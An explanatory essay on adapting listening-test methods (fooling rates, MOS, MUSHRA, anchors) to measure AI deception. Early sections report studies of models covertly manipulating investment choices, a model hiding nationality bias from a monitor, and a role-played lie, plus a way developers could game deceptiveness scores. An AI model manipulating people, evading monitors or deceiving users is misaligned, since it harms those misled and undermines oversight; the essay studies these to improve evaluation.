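# Measuring an AI system's capacity to deceive human judges with methods from listening tests

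## What a test of deceptiveness measures

In a listening test, people hear recorded or synthetic sound and report on it: what words they caught, how good it sounded, or whether a human produced it. Telephone engineers were running such tests a century ago, and speech scientists now use them to find out whether people can tell an artificial voice from a real one. AI systems that write and converse raise the broader question of how well a system can mislead the people who deal with it. Few researchers have explicitly applied listening-test methods to this question, so most of the lessons for studying AI deception are inferred from speech research.

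*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of the speech synthesiser Qwen3-TTS, uses trials in which a person hears two clips of the same words, one a recording of a human speaker and the other a computer's imitation. The clips come in random order, and the person may replay both before picking the real one. The person is the judge, and each clip is a stimulus. The ground truth is the record of which clip came from the human, and it determines whether the judge's answer is correct. A judge who hears no difference and guesses will be right half the time on average, so the chance level is 50%. With four clips to choose from, it would be 25%. Over a hundred two-clip trials, guessing usually gives between 40 and 60 correct answers, so a score of 55 is only weak evidence that the judge can hear a difference.

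The same test can be run with two written answers to a factual question, one true and one false, in place of the clips. The judge has to pick the true one, and the chance level is unchanged. But the correct choice now depends on a fact about the world, which the judge may already know, rather than on where a sound came from. A chemist who spots the wrong answer to a chemistry question may have shown only that she knows chemistry. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise the same worry about automatic monitors: a monitor that catches a lie only because it knows the right answer is not really detecting deception.

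Clips have this problem too. Listeners in *Beyond the Benchmark* noticed that synthetic voices kept too steady a pace, which is a property of the voices themselves. They also noticed background talkers, and the radio beeps around air-traffic-control messages, which occurred only in the real recordings. A judge who relies on the beeps will score well without having learned anything about the voice.

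### Three outcomes

People who say that an AI system deceived someone may mean any of three things. The first is passing as human, where a judge takes a machine's output for a person's. The second is undetected falsehood, where a judge accepts a false statement or fails to pick out the deceptive speaker. The third is persuasion, which is a change in a person's belief or behaviour, measured against a control group.

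A system can do very well on one of these and fail on another. Most perception tests of synthetic speech use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context, according to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams. A cloned voice that reads such a sentence and convinces every judge it is human has not asserted anything false about the world or changed anyone's mind about anything else.

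*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports experiments with 10,101 participants, and its finance experiments show the reverse case. The researchers told people that they were trying out an AI-driven investment platform, so passing as human was not part of the test. The model had covert instructions to promote one of two funds. People who chatted with it shifted their planned investment toward that fund more often than people who had read one-sided information cards. This held even for a version of the model instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive. If that version followed those instructions, it succeeded at persuasion but at neither of the other outcomes.

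A falsehood can also go undetected without misleading the reader about its source or changing what the reader believes. Suppose a chatbot, plainly labelled as one, repeats a common misconception to a reader who already holds it. The reader accepts the statement but believes the same thing a control group would have believed.

Even within speech, scores can depend on how the question is worded. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), one group of listeners said which of two agents sounded more like a real person, and another group said which they would rather talk to. The two measures diverged, so a humanness score may not predict whether callers will like a voice.

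The natural summary for passing as human and for undetected falsehood is a fooling rate, the share of machine-made or deceptive stimuli that judges accept as human or honest. *The State Of TTS* (2025) defines a version for speech. Listeners hear one clip at a time and label it human or machine, and the rate is the percentage of machine clips they label human. Persuasion has no fooling rate, because a changed mind is neither a correct nor an incorrect verdict. Measuring it requires a comparison with the control group instead.

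A fooling rate from single clips is easy to misread. A judge who calls everything human will hand a rate of 100% to the worst robot voice ever built, so the figure needs a companion, the share of genuine human clips that the same judges accept. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares listeners in 2021 and 2026. Their accuracy on fake clips went from 72.9% to 71.2%, which puts the fooling rate at about 27% and then 29%. Over the same period the share of real clips they accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Anyone who looked only at the fooling rate would have concluded that hardly anything had happened. (Measures called sensitivity and criterion exist to separate a judge's ability from a judge's suspicion.)

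### Capacity, propensity and intent

Capacity is what a system can do when asked, and propensity is what it does unasked. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false promises, in a model's replies about public policy. When the prompt explicitly told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When the prompt gave it a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, 8.8% did. The lower figure is the better measure of propensity, but an imperfect one, because the prompt still gave the model a position to promote.

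Neither percentage measures whether the manipulation worked. In the same policy conversations, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, despite a more than threefold difference in cues. So "capacity to deceive" can mean the ability to attempt deception or the ability to succeed at it. Researchers can count attempts from transcripts, but they need human participants to measure success.

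Whether a system intends to deceive is a further question. Smith and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reserve the term strategic deception for a system that systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines to get into the garden, with no need of the toilet, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A bluffing poker player acts because of what the opponent will believe. Changing the circumstances helps distinguish the last two cases. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is visibly sceptical, that suggests habit rather than a plan.

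A stick insect can have a high fooling rate on this scale, and so can a good speech synthesiser. Nobody thinks the synthesiser intends to deceive, so speech researchers never had to settle the question of intent. Researchers who test language models do have to address it if they want to report more than how often judges were wrong. Smith and colleagues discuss, for example, a model that its developers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. We cannot tell from the summaries alone whether the model was concealing its bias or had learned a reflex of word choice.

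### A model told to play a liar

Language models trained to be honest do not lie readily, so experimenters often give them a role to play. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark meant to measure honesty, casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and included narration about snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

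Smith and colleagues doubt that label. Actors and novelists also say false things on purpose, but their audiences know it is fiction. The researchers asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to turn up in real use, and all but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such a prompt, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher. When told to stop role-playing, the model almost always returned to its own identity. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because asking a model whether a scene is realistic may itself prompt the doubt.

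Other cases are hard to classify as deception for different reasons. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. When a user claimed that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a bioweapon, Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct him. Because it admitted this immediately, it was making little effort to deceive him.

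On their account, the underlying problem is that we usually work out what someone believes from what that person wants and does. We can guess what an animal wants, such as food or escape, but a language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and its only action in a chat is to produce more text. They suggest that systems which take real actions may be easier to interpret, because an action can contradict a statement.

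The paper leaves open whether the role-playing model is deceiving. For a test of capacity with human judges, this matters less than one might expect, though that is an inference, since the paper is about detectors. A judge who has never seen the secret-agent prompt doesn't know that the model is playing a role. If she reads the reply and concludes that the documents are safe, she has a false belief, whatever the model intended. A lie told on request is therefore fair evidence of capacity, but it is poor evidence of propensity, because somebody requested it, and almost no evidence of intent.

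Even as a measure of capacity, a low fooling rate can mislead, because the model may never have seriously tried to deceive. A model that interprets the prompt as a writing exercise will write fiction, and Gemini's stage directions would probably make any judge suspicious.

### System, judge and setting

Between 1915 and 1925 the Thomas A. Edison Company staged recitals, called tone tests, at which a singer performed beside a phonograph playing her own recordings. At the end the lights went down, the singer left, and the lights came up on the machine playing alone. Newspapers reported that it was almost impossible to tell the two apart. *Is It Live or Is It Edison?* (McKee, 2015) gives several reasons for caution. Edison chose singers who could imitate the sound of their records, and the soprano Anna Case recalled matching her voice to the machine's. He allowed only instruments that recorded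 well. Many people in smaller towns had never heard a professional concert, so they had little to compare the phonograph with. The recordings were good for their time, but the result depended on the phonograph, the audience and the staging together, and might have been quite different with another audience.

Any score in a test of deceptiveness likewise depends on both the system and the judge. Low accuracy may mean that the system is a skilled deceiver or that the judge is a weak one, and a single score can't distinguish the two. Varying one while keeping the other fixed helps. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, listeners correctly identified 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a research collection, but only 61.3% of those from commercial speech services, which points to a difference between the systems. A machine-learning detector scored about 95% overall in both years, more than 20 points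 above the human listeners, so the clips contained evidence that people were missing.

Judges who fail to identify synthetic speech may still hear some difference. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of utterances that they suspected were synthetic. On fully synthetic speech, the participants did worse than chance. Yet their ratings of qualities such as expressiveness and clarity still differed between the kinds of utterance, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people heard a difference but could not use it. If the study had collected only the marks, the participants would have seemed unable to hear any difference.

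The setting matters as much. In *The State Of TTS*, listeners wear headphones in a quiet place and hear each clip to the end, knowing that some clips are artificial. Someone who answers a call from an apparent relative in trouble has none of these advantages but does know the relative's voice. It is hard to say in general which listener would be better at detecting artificial speech, and a laboratory fooling rate does not settle the question.

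Persuasion scores also depend on the setting, including the control group. Akbulut and colleagues found the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health, with marked differences between India and the two Western countries in the study. In health, the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the information cards did. The cards, which were written as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive there, which may explain part of the model's weak result.

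### Where listening tests come from

The engineers who invented listening tests found almost immediately that the listener affected the results. Early telephones distorted speech badly, and from 1919 Bell Telephone Laboratories measured the distortion with articulation tests. A caller read out mostly meaningless syllables, a listener at the other end wrote down what he heard, and the fraction he got right was called the articulation. *The Perception of Speech and Its Relation to Telephony* (Fletcher and Galt, 1950) reproduces a record sheet from 1928 on which the listener got 34 of 66 syllables right, or about 52%. Counting individual speech sounds instead gives 79%.

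A poor score might come from a bad line, a mumbling caller or an unpractised listener. To account for this, Fletcher and Galt defined a telephone system as any combination of talker and listener. They gave each pair a proficiency factor, which is the product of one number for the talker and one for the listener. If the talker uses a language that the listener does not know, the factor is zero and so is the score, however good the line.

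By 1950 telephone lines had improved, and Bell was paying more attention to loudness, naturalness and annoyance, which could not be measured by checking whether listeners wrote down the correct syllable. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) later standardised opinion tests for telephony; ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) is still in force. Those methods proved inadequate for broadcast sound, where engineers wanted to compare codecs, the programs that compress audio. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), first issued in 2001, serves that purpose. It has a section on selecting listeners, and states that a result is in principle valid only for the group who took part.

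Researchers in speech synthesis adopted the opinion test. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, dates the field's first large-scale listening test to the Blizzard Challenge of 2005, a competition between synthesisers with mostly untrained listeners. He notes that the designers of any such test must decide who listens, what they hear, and what they judge. None of these decisions is easy. In the 2019 challenge, speech experts rated one system as natural as recorded speech while other groups of listeners did not, the opposite of what one might expect.

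King also thinks that synthetic speech has recently gone from sounding good to sounding natural enough that listeners may mistake it for real speech. When listeners judge whether speech is real, their answers can again be marked right or wrong, as they could for the caller's syllables in 1919. But Bell's engineers counted a listener's mistake against the system, while in a test of deceptiveness it counts as the system's success. Careless judges, who made a telephone look worse than it was, therefore make a deceptive system look better than it is.

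## Rating scales and how the other stimuli move the scores

In the most common listening test in speech synthesis, listeners hear one clip at a time and rate how natural it sounds by choosing one of five labels. The average of their ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). A researcher studying deception could borrow this format by asking judges, "How convincing is this answer?" The test would be cheap to run and produce a single number, but that number would depend a good deal on what else the judges rated in the same session.

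### From five labels to one number

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) used a fairly typical procedure in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*. Listeners rated how natural, meaning human-sounding, each recording was from 1 ("Bad") to 5 ("Excellent"). They rated each clip separately and never heard two versions of one sentence in the same questionnaire. Three synthesisers each produced clips of 50 sentences, and nine people rated every clip, so each synthesiser's MOS is the mean of 450 ratings. Listeners rated recordings of a human speaker in the same way, as a control.

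A different sample of listeners would have given a slightly different average, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval to show this chance variation. The margin on either side of the average is usually 1.96 times the standard deviation of the ratings, divided by the square root of the number of ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.1 and 450 ratings, the margin is about 0.1, so a score of 3.4 is reported as 3.3 to 3.5. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the ratings as independent. In some of these tests the same nine people rated everything, and someone who is generous to one clip is likely to be generous to the next. The margin also doesn't account for the possibility that the same people would have answered differently in a different test.

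Averaging the labels is also questionable. They have an order, but nothing guarantees that the step from "poor" to "fair" is as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". Suppose one voice gets ten ratings of 4, and another gets six 5s and four 2s. The first averages 4.0 and the second 3.8. If "excellent" counted as 6 instead of 5, the same answers would put the second voice ahead, 4.4 to 4.0.

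Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014), in *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, think averaging ratings is defensible. They cite the 2008 Blizzard Challenge, where a comparison with an unnumbered slider suggested that listeners treat the steps of the rating scale as equal. Zielinski (2016), in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, is more wary and advises against tying verbal labels to fixed points on a scale. On that view, a score of 4.0 does not establish that listeners found a voice "good".

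### The same voice in better company

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much a system's score depends on the other systems in the test. They started from an existing test in which listeners had rated 187 systems together. These covered more than a decade of synthetic voices and included some recordings of real people. They then had new listeners rate only the 93 highest-scoring systems, and repeated this with the top 46, 23 and 11. The instructions told all the new listeners that the voice was computer-generated, although five of the top 11 "systems" were human speech.

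In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a 1. When people heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s. This is range-equalizing bias, the tendency of judges to use the whole scale however similar the stimuli are. An earlier review likened it to a "rubber ruler". The effect was only partial, though. Listeners who had never heard the bad systems still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so they must have brought some standard of their own.

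The scores of the systems at the bottom of each new group fell the most. One entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge dropped by 1.28 points and came last among the 11. The largest falls in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11, so removing the worse half of the systems was enough to lower one system's score by about a point. The largest gain in any test was 0.15. Some of the falls may reflect earlier luck, since a system that reached the top group through a lucky score would probably score lower in any new test, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original rank of the system that fell the most was unreliable. But each original score came from 304 ratings, so luck should account for only one or two tenths of a point of the 1.28-point drop.

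Testing a narrower range of systems also revealed differences between the good ones. In the original data, only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among 11 systems differed significantly, meaning by more than chance would readily produce. The table shows results for the same 11 systems in each test.

| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 2 |
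| 93 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 |

More data does not seem to explain this rise, because the test with 93 systems found more differences than the original despite having fewer than half as many ratings per system. The bad voices in the original seem to have taken up the lower part of the scale and squeezed the good ones together at the top. The two pairs that differed in the original kept their order in every test, but the rest of the ranking was much less stable. In the narrowest test, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.31, where 1 would mean an identical order.

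Cooper and Yamagishi therefore recommend using a narrow range of quality in the test to separate systems of similar quality. In such a test, a small difference may look large, and a decent system may get a very low score.

Adding better systems can do the same damage as removing worse ones. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took the best representative of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and tested them beside four modern systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. Their order did not change, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Listeners in 2022 may have expected more of a computer voice than listeners in 2013 did, so the re-run alone cannot show that the modern systems caused the drop. The same team later reported four experiments based on the 2013 challenge. According to *Innovative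 Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a statement from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them work, scores changed when better or worse systems were present.

Something similar may have happened unintentionally in the literature. Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser that Google researchers introduced in 2018, scored 4.53 in its original paper, which described its quality as close to natural speech. It scored 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in another from 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, remark that the system's naturalness seems to have got worse over the years, but warn that the scores can't be compared directly because the listeners, sentences, training data and even the rating increments differed. They treat the decline only as a hint that the systems being compared become closer in quality as synthesisers improve. Chiang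 and colleagues' results support this warning. Identical clips from one copy of Tacotron 2 scored 3.73 with American workers on a crowdsourcing site and 2.87 with British workers on the same site, even though the competing systems were the same.

### Wording, expectation and accent

Cooper and Yamagishi list other influences on ratings that earlier research had documented. These include what judges heard most recently, what they expect, how often a kind of stimulus appears, and how the rating page looks. The labels on the scale are also unevenly spaced in meaning, and the spacing may vary between languages. Google's *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* (2019) reports that the same sentence receives substantially different average ratings when played alone and when played with its neighbours.

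The wording of the question is easier to control, and its effects can be large. Chiang and colleagues played the same clips to four separate groups of Americans, each with different instructions. Listeners asked about distortion gave a synthesiser called VITS 3.98, well ahead of the other two systems. Another group, told to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise together, gave it 2.95 and put it last. The drop of a full point is hard to dismiss, though with about nine people in each group, some of it could come from differences between the listeners. The last place means much less, since the next system scored 2.96. Both groups could be right, because the questions cover different qualities and a voice can be free of crackle but still stress the wrong words.

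Smaller changes in wording also affect scores. Dall and colleagues had people rate recordings of human speakers, some chatting and some reading aloud. The basic instruction was to rate how natural each sentence was, to which one group's version added "if you were having a conversation" and another's added "if somebody was reading aloud". The recordings of reading scored 2.98 with the basic instruction, 2.62 with the conversation wording and 3.67 with the reading wording. All the speakers were human, so the groups evidently understood "natural" differently.

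Naturalness may cover too many things to be a good question. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides it into ten categories, including wrong sounds, misplaced stress, unsuitable emotion and a voice that changes identity halfway through. Narrower questions still don't guarantee agreement. The study's three trained linguists agreed well on whether a word had its stress in the right place, but considerably less well on whether a delivery was expressive enough.

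Foreign accents produce the most awkward result for anyone who wants to use naturalness ratings to measure whether speech passes as human. For *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese. The clips were real recordings of four Americans and twenty Japanese learners of English, all reading English sentences. Software first cleaned up the background noise so that the poorer recording conditions of the Japanese clips would not lower their scores. When asked simply how natural the speech sounded, the native English listeners gave the Americans 4.28 and the Japanese learners 2.75.

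The researchers also ran the human recordings through WORLD, a program that takes speech apart and rebuilds it, and the rebuilt American voices still scored 3.69. Native English listeners thus rated these voices as considerably more natural than unprocessed recordings of Japanese people. Asking how "human-like" the speech sounded narrowed the gap between the unprocessed American and Japanese recordings from 1.53 points to 1.06 among English raters, and from 0.90 to 0.35 among Japanese raters, who know the accent better. A gap also remained when the instructions asked how natural the clip sounded as non-native speech.

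This study suggests that the choice of human speakers for comparison can decide whether a synthesiser passes as human. If many of those speakers have an accent unfamiliar to the judges, a synthesiser with a standard American voice could be rated more human than the people. I expect a similar problem with text by second-language writers, but I am extrapolating from speech.

### King's verdict

Simon King has concluded that the MOS paradigm is "no longer fit for purpose", and he kept that judgement when he revised his report in November 2026. He has led the Blizzard Challenge evaluations since 2007 and co-authored both the re-run and the wording study by Dall and colleagues. He sees two fundamental faults in the paradigm: listeners hear each clip without any context, and the score depends on which other systems are in the test. He advises readers to ignore any MOS presented as an absolute value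 or compared with a score from another test, which would mean rejecting many published claims.

King also has the practical complaint that researchers seldom define naturalness for their listeners, who are likely to confuse it with audio quality. He adds that a single overall score doesn't show why one system beat another. In some evaluations, listeners even rate synthetic speech as more natural than recordings of people. King attributes this mostly to careless design, such as using human sentences cut out of a longer reading, so that their intonation no longer fits.

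Other researchers put more weight on saturation, where good systems all score near the top and the scale stops separating them. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of synthetic speech, raises this problem, and *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) found it in isolated five-point ratings but not in MUSHRA, where listeners rate several versions side by side. In the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, Microsoft's entry scored 4.3 on MOS against 4.4 for human speech, but 0.75 against 0.94 on MUSHRA, according to *MuLanTTS* (2023). Weak competitors may have contributed to the saturation. *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), from another team in the same challenge, attributes the compressed scale among the best entries to two very poor baseline systems.

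That fits with Cooper and Yamagishi's results, where the good systems' scores spread out again once the bad systems were removed. Saturation therefore depends partly on which systems are tested together. A researcher can reduce it by choosing a different set, but the new scores then can't be compared with the old ones. King's preferred single replacement is MUSHRA, although he would rather see a range of methods. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) found that MUSHRA scores also shifted, by up to 22%, which they attributed to the range and spacing of the stimuli.

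### "How convincing is this answer?"

Suppose that judges rate how convincing written answers are, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "completely". The experiments on range-equalizing bias used speech, so we can only infer that judges of text would stretch the scale in the same way. Dall and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instructions can reverse which text people rate higher. They showed people written sentences, some from novels and news and others transcribed from conversation, and asked them to imagine hearing the sentences. When people imagined a conversation, the transcripts scored 3.81 and the novels and news scored 2.73. When they imagined somebody reading aloud, the transcripts scored 3.07 and the novels and news scored 3.76. But people had produced all of the sentences, and the experiment did not vary the range of quality, so it does not show how much a rating of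 one AI model's text depends on the other models in the test.

The mechanism could plausibly apply to text. "Convincing" has no natural unit, so a judge may use the other answers on the screen to decide what each score means.

Suppose a laboratory has a model write false answers to a hundred questions. In March, judges rate these answers mixed in with those of three weaker models. In November, new judges rate the same answers mixed in with those of three stronger models. Assume that three-quarters of each rating comes from the judge's own standard, which would give the model 3.4, and one-quarter from the model's place in the range of the four models being rated. In March the model is the most convincing of the four, so its place counts as 5 and its score is 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.8. In November it is the least convincing, so its place counts as 1 and its score is 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 1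 = 2.8.

The model's deceptiveness score has fallen by a full point even though its answers are the same, and a reader who saw one of them outside the test would be just as likely to believe it as before. The laboratory might well mistakenly credit the drop to its safety training. This example is a bad case, since the model goes from first place to last, but drops at least as large have occurred in speech tests.

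I worry more about the opposite mistake. If the model and its competitors all became more convincing at about the same rate, the ratings might hardly change, and a laboratory that tracked them from year to year would be reassured while its judges accepted more and more false answers. Developers who want a low deceptiveness score also have an incentive to choose very persuasive models for comparison, since this lowers the score without changing their own model or breaking any rule of the test.

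Comparisons within a single test are safer, because all the answers share the same context. A laboratory could have the same judges rate the March model and its successor alongside the same other models, and report the difference. The size of that difference would still depend on which other models were included, since small gaps are magnified when all the models are similar, so the laboratory would need to publish which models took part and exactly what it asked. The scores would also reflect only how convincing the judges thought the answers were, not whether anyone's beliefs changed.

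## Hidden references and anchors

To steady listeners' ratings, MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), ITU's method for comparing codecs, includes fixed points in every trial: a clip that is as good as possible (the reference) and one that is plainly bad (the anchor). A test of deception would need fixed points too, but they are harder to choose because nobody knows in advance how believable an honest answer ought to be.

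### A MUSHRA trial

Suppose a broadcaster wants to compare eight codecs. On each screen, the listener has one button labelled as the reference, which plays the original recording, and eleven unlabelled buttons. Eight of these play the codecs' versions of the recording, and one plays the original again, which is the hidden reference. The other two play anchors, which are muffled copies of the original: one lacks the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other those above 7 kHz. The listener can switch between the clips freely and gives each unlabelled clip a score from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal parts, labelled from "bad" to "excellent".

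ITU tells listeners that at least one clip must get 100, since the original is among them. Listeners therefore have to recognize the original as well as rate the clips, and ITU uses this to screen them. It excludes anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, which means four or more times in a 20-item test. The same limit applies to scoring the 7 kHz anchor above 90. *Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025), for example, excluded one of 25 participants for not correctly identifying the reference.

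Researchers often use a reduced version of the design. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026) kept the clean reference and a muffled anchor but used only eight listeners. *Efficient Audio Enhancement with a Differentiable Psychoacoustic Loss* (2026) used a single anchor and no hidden reference to limit listener fatigue. Without the hidden reference, it lacked the usual check on whether listeners could recognise the original.

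MUSHRA is meant for systems of intermediate quality. ITU prefers scores between 20 and 80, and warns that a test may be invalid if most systems score above 80. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) describes a stricter design, BS.1116, for barely audible flaws. According to ITU, that standard is still in force.

In BS.1116, the listener hears three clips. Clip A is the original, and clips B and C are the processed version and a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference, in random order. The listener compares both with A and grades them from 5.0, for an imperceptible flaw, down to 1.0, for a very annoying one. Researchers subtract the hidden reference's grade from the processed clip's grade. A listener who gives the processed clip 4.2 and the reference 5.0 produces a difference of −0.8, while one who mistakes one clip for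 the other produces a positive difference. A listener who is guessing will average about zero, and the ITU recommends discarding listeners whose average is not reliably below that.

Both designs assume that the original is right. In BS.1116, researchers must treat any difference a listener perceives from the reference as an impairment. That is sensible for a codec, which is meant to reproduce a recording, but much less so for a speech synthesiser, because there are many good ways to say a sentence. King's example is "I like apples", in which a speaker might stress any one of the three words. If the labelled recording stresses "apples", a listener may mark down a synthesiser for stressing "like", even though nothing is wrong with that.

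### The MANGO study

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Rethinking MUSHRA*. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil and released them as the MANGO dataset. Of these listeners, 213 took the standard test and the rest took modified tests. Each person rated 100 sentences in five versions: one from each of three synthesisers (FastSpeech 2, VITS and StyleTTS 2), a hidden human recording, and an anchor. Listeners were told to consider naturalness and overall quality.

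The researchers also asked 15 listeners in each language to compare a synthetic clip with a human one without knowing which was which. Listeners scored the difference from −3 to +3, where a positive score favoured the synthesiser. In Tamil, StyleTTS 2 averaged +0.24 ± 0.09. Listeners preferred it in 54% of comparisons and the human in 41%. Yet in the standard MUSHRA test, StyleTTS 2 scored 71.38 and the human recordings scored 85.22.

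The advantage in the blind pairs was slight, given that listeners answered in steps of 0.5, so the two may have been about equally good. Even that is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 points. The results in the other languages conflicted in the same way. In Hindi, VITS was almost level with the human in blind pairs, at −0.10, but 16.5 points behind in MUSHRA. In a smaller English test, StyleTTS 2 scored +0.21 in blind pairs but trailed by 9 points in MUSHRA.

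Varadhan and colleagues blame reference-matching bias, the tendency to mark a stimulus down for differing from the reference, even when it is as good or better. In a follow-up survey of 89 participants, 55% said they preferred one of two systems because it was closer to the reference. But the survey listed that reason as an answer option, which may have led more people to choose it.

Another, more mundane explanation is that listeners may recognise the hidden reference, which is the same clip as the labelled one, and give it a high score without thinking much about how natural it sounds. This would raise the human's score, whereas reference-matching would lower the synthesiser's.

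### The two anchors

For the Hindi test, the researchers made the anchor in roughly the traditional way, by muffling the human recordings, which removed the treble but kept the speaker's rhythm and intonation. An anchor should mark a lower part of the scale, but this one scored 70.81, above all three synthesisers. Varadhan and colleagues think that listeners rewarded it for resembling the reference. Listeners were asked about naturalness, so they may also have judged that the speaker sounded natural despite the poor sound quality.

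Under either explanation, the anchor had the wrong kind of flaw. The ITU recommends anchors whose faults resemble those of the systems in the test. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) describes a pilot in which participants found it harder to judge codecs alongside a muffled anchor, so the researchers used a heavily compressed one instead.

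Varadhan and colleagues made the Tamil anchor by flattening the pitch of StyleTTS 2's speech, slowing it down, and making it mispronounce, skip and repeat words. The anchor scored a suitably low 20.08. Even alongside such a bad clip, StyleTTS 2 trailed the human by 14 points. The researchers concluded that low-quality anchors seem to have no effect on the other scores, and they see merit in leaving anchors out.

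The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. No language had both anchors in the standard test, so comparing the anchors also means comparing languages, listeners and voices. In *MUSHRA-1S*, the researchers changed the anchor while testing the same codecs. The better anchor lowered the codecs' scores, and when listeners rated one codec at a time, two codecs swapped ranks. The researchers could not fully explain the swap. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that without anchors, MUSHRA-like scores are only relative, much like MOS.

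The word "anchor" may itself influence listeners. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group of listeners, who were trained to hear flaws but mostly had no experience with MUSHRA, gave the 7 kHz anchor unduly low scores. The researchers suspect this was partly because ITU's instructions mention an anchor.

### Two remedies

Varadhan and colleagues tried two changes to the test. The first removed the labelled reference but kept the human recording hidden among the other clips. The second gave listeners detailed score sheets. Separate groups of listeners took each version, including one that combined both changes. The table shows the best synthesiser in each language.

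| Version of the test | Hindi: VITS | Hindi: human | Tamil: StyleTTS 2 | Tamil: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 67.65 | 84.18 | 71.38 | 85.22 |
| No labelled reference | 68.75 | 76.39 | 76.64 | 78.69 |
| Score sheets | 75.62 | 90.87 | 88.82 | 94.61 |
| Both changes | 85.68 | 88.63 | 91.10 | 95.99 |

Removing the label shrank the gap between the human's and the synthesiser's scores from 13.8 points to 2.1 in Tamil, and from 16.5 to 7.6 in Hindi. In Tamil, the human's score fell about as much as the synthesiser's rose, but in Hindi the human's score fell by 7.8 points while VITS's rose by only 1.1. The Hindi result suggests that listeners had raised the score of a clip they recognised by more than they had lowered the synthesiser's.

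A further Hindi test complicates this account. The researchers kept the standard design but added a fourth synthesiser and a second copy of VITS. The two copies of VITS scored 68.99 and 68.47, so listeners were consistent on average. But the human recordings scored 76.39, exactly the same as without the label. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the figure is right, something other than removing the label can lower the reference's score just as much.

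The score sheets addressed a different problem, listeners' disagreement about what to penalise. Listeners counted specific faults and marked liveliness, voice quality and rhythm out of 100. The final score was the average of these marks, minus 25 points for each skipped word, 10 for each severe mispronunciation, and 5 for each lesser fault. A clip with marks of 90, 85 and 95, one skipped word and one mild mispronunciation would score 90 − 25 − 5 = 60.

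With the sheets, the standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, though the test took nearly twice as long. Part of that fall probably comes from the marks the sheets suggested, which were 70 for robotic delivery and 60 for speech that was much too fast or slow. A clip could hardly reach the bottom of the scale unless the listener also counted errors. The very bad Tamil anchor's score rose from 20 to 45. The sheets alone also did little to reduce the Hindi gap, which remained above 15 points.

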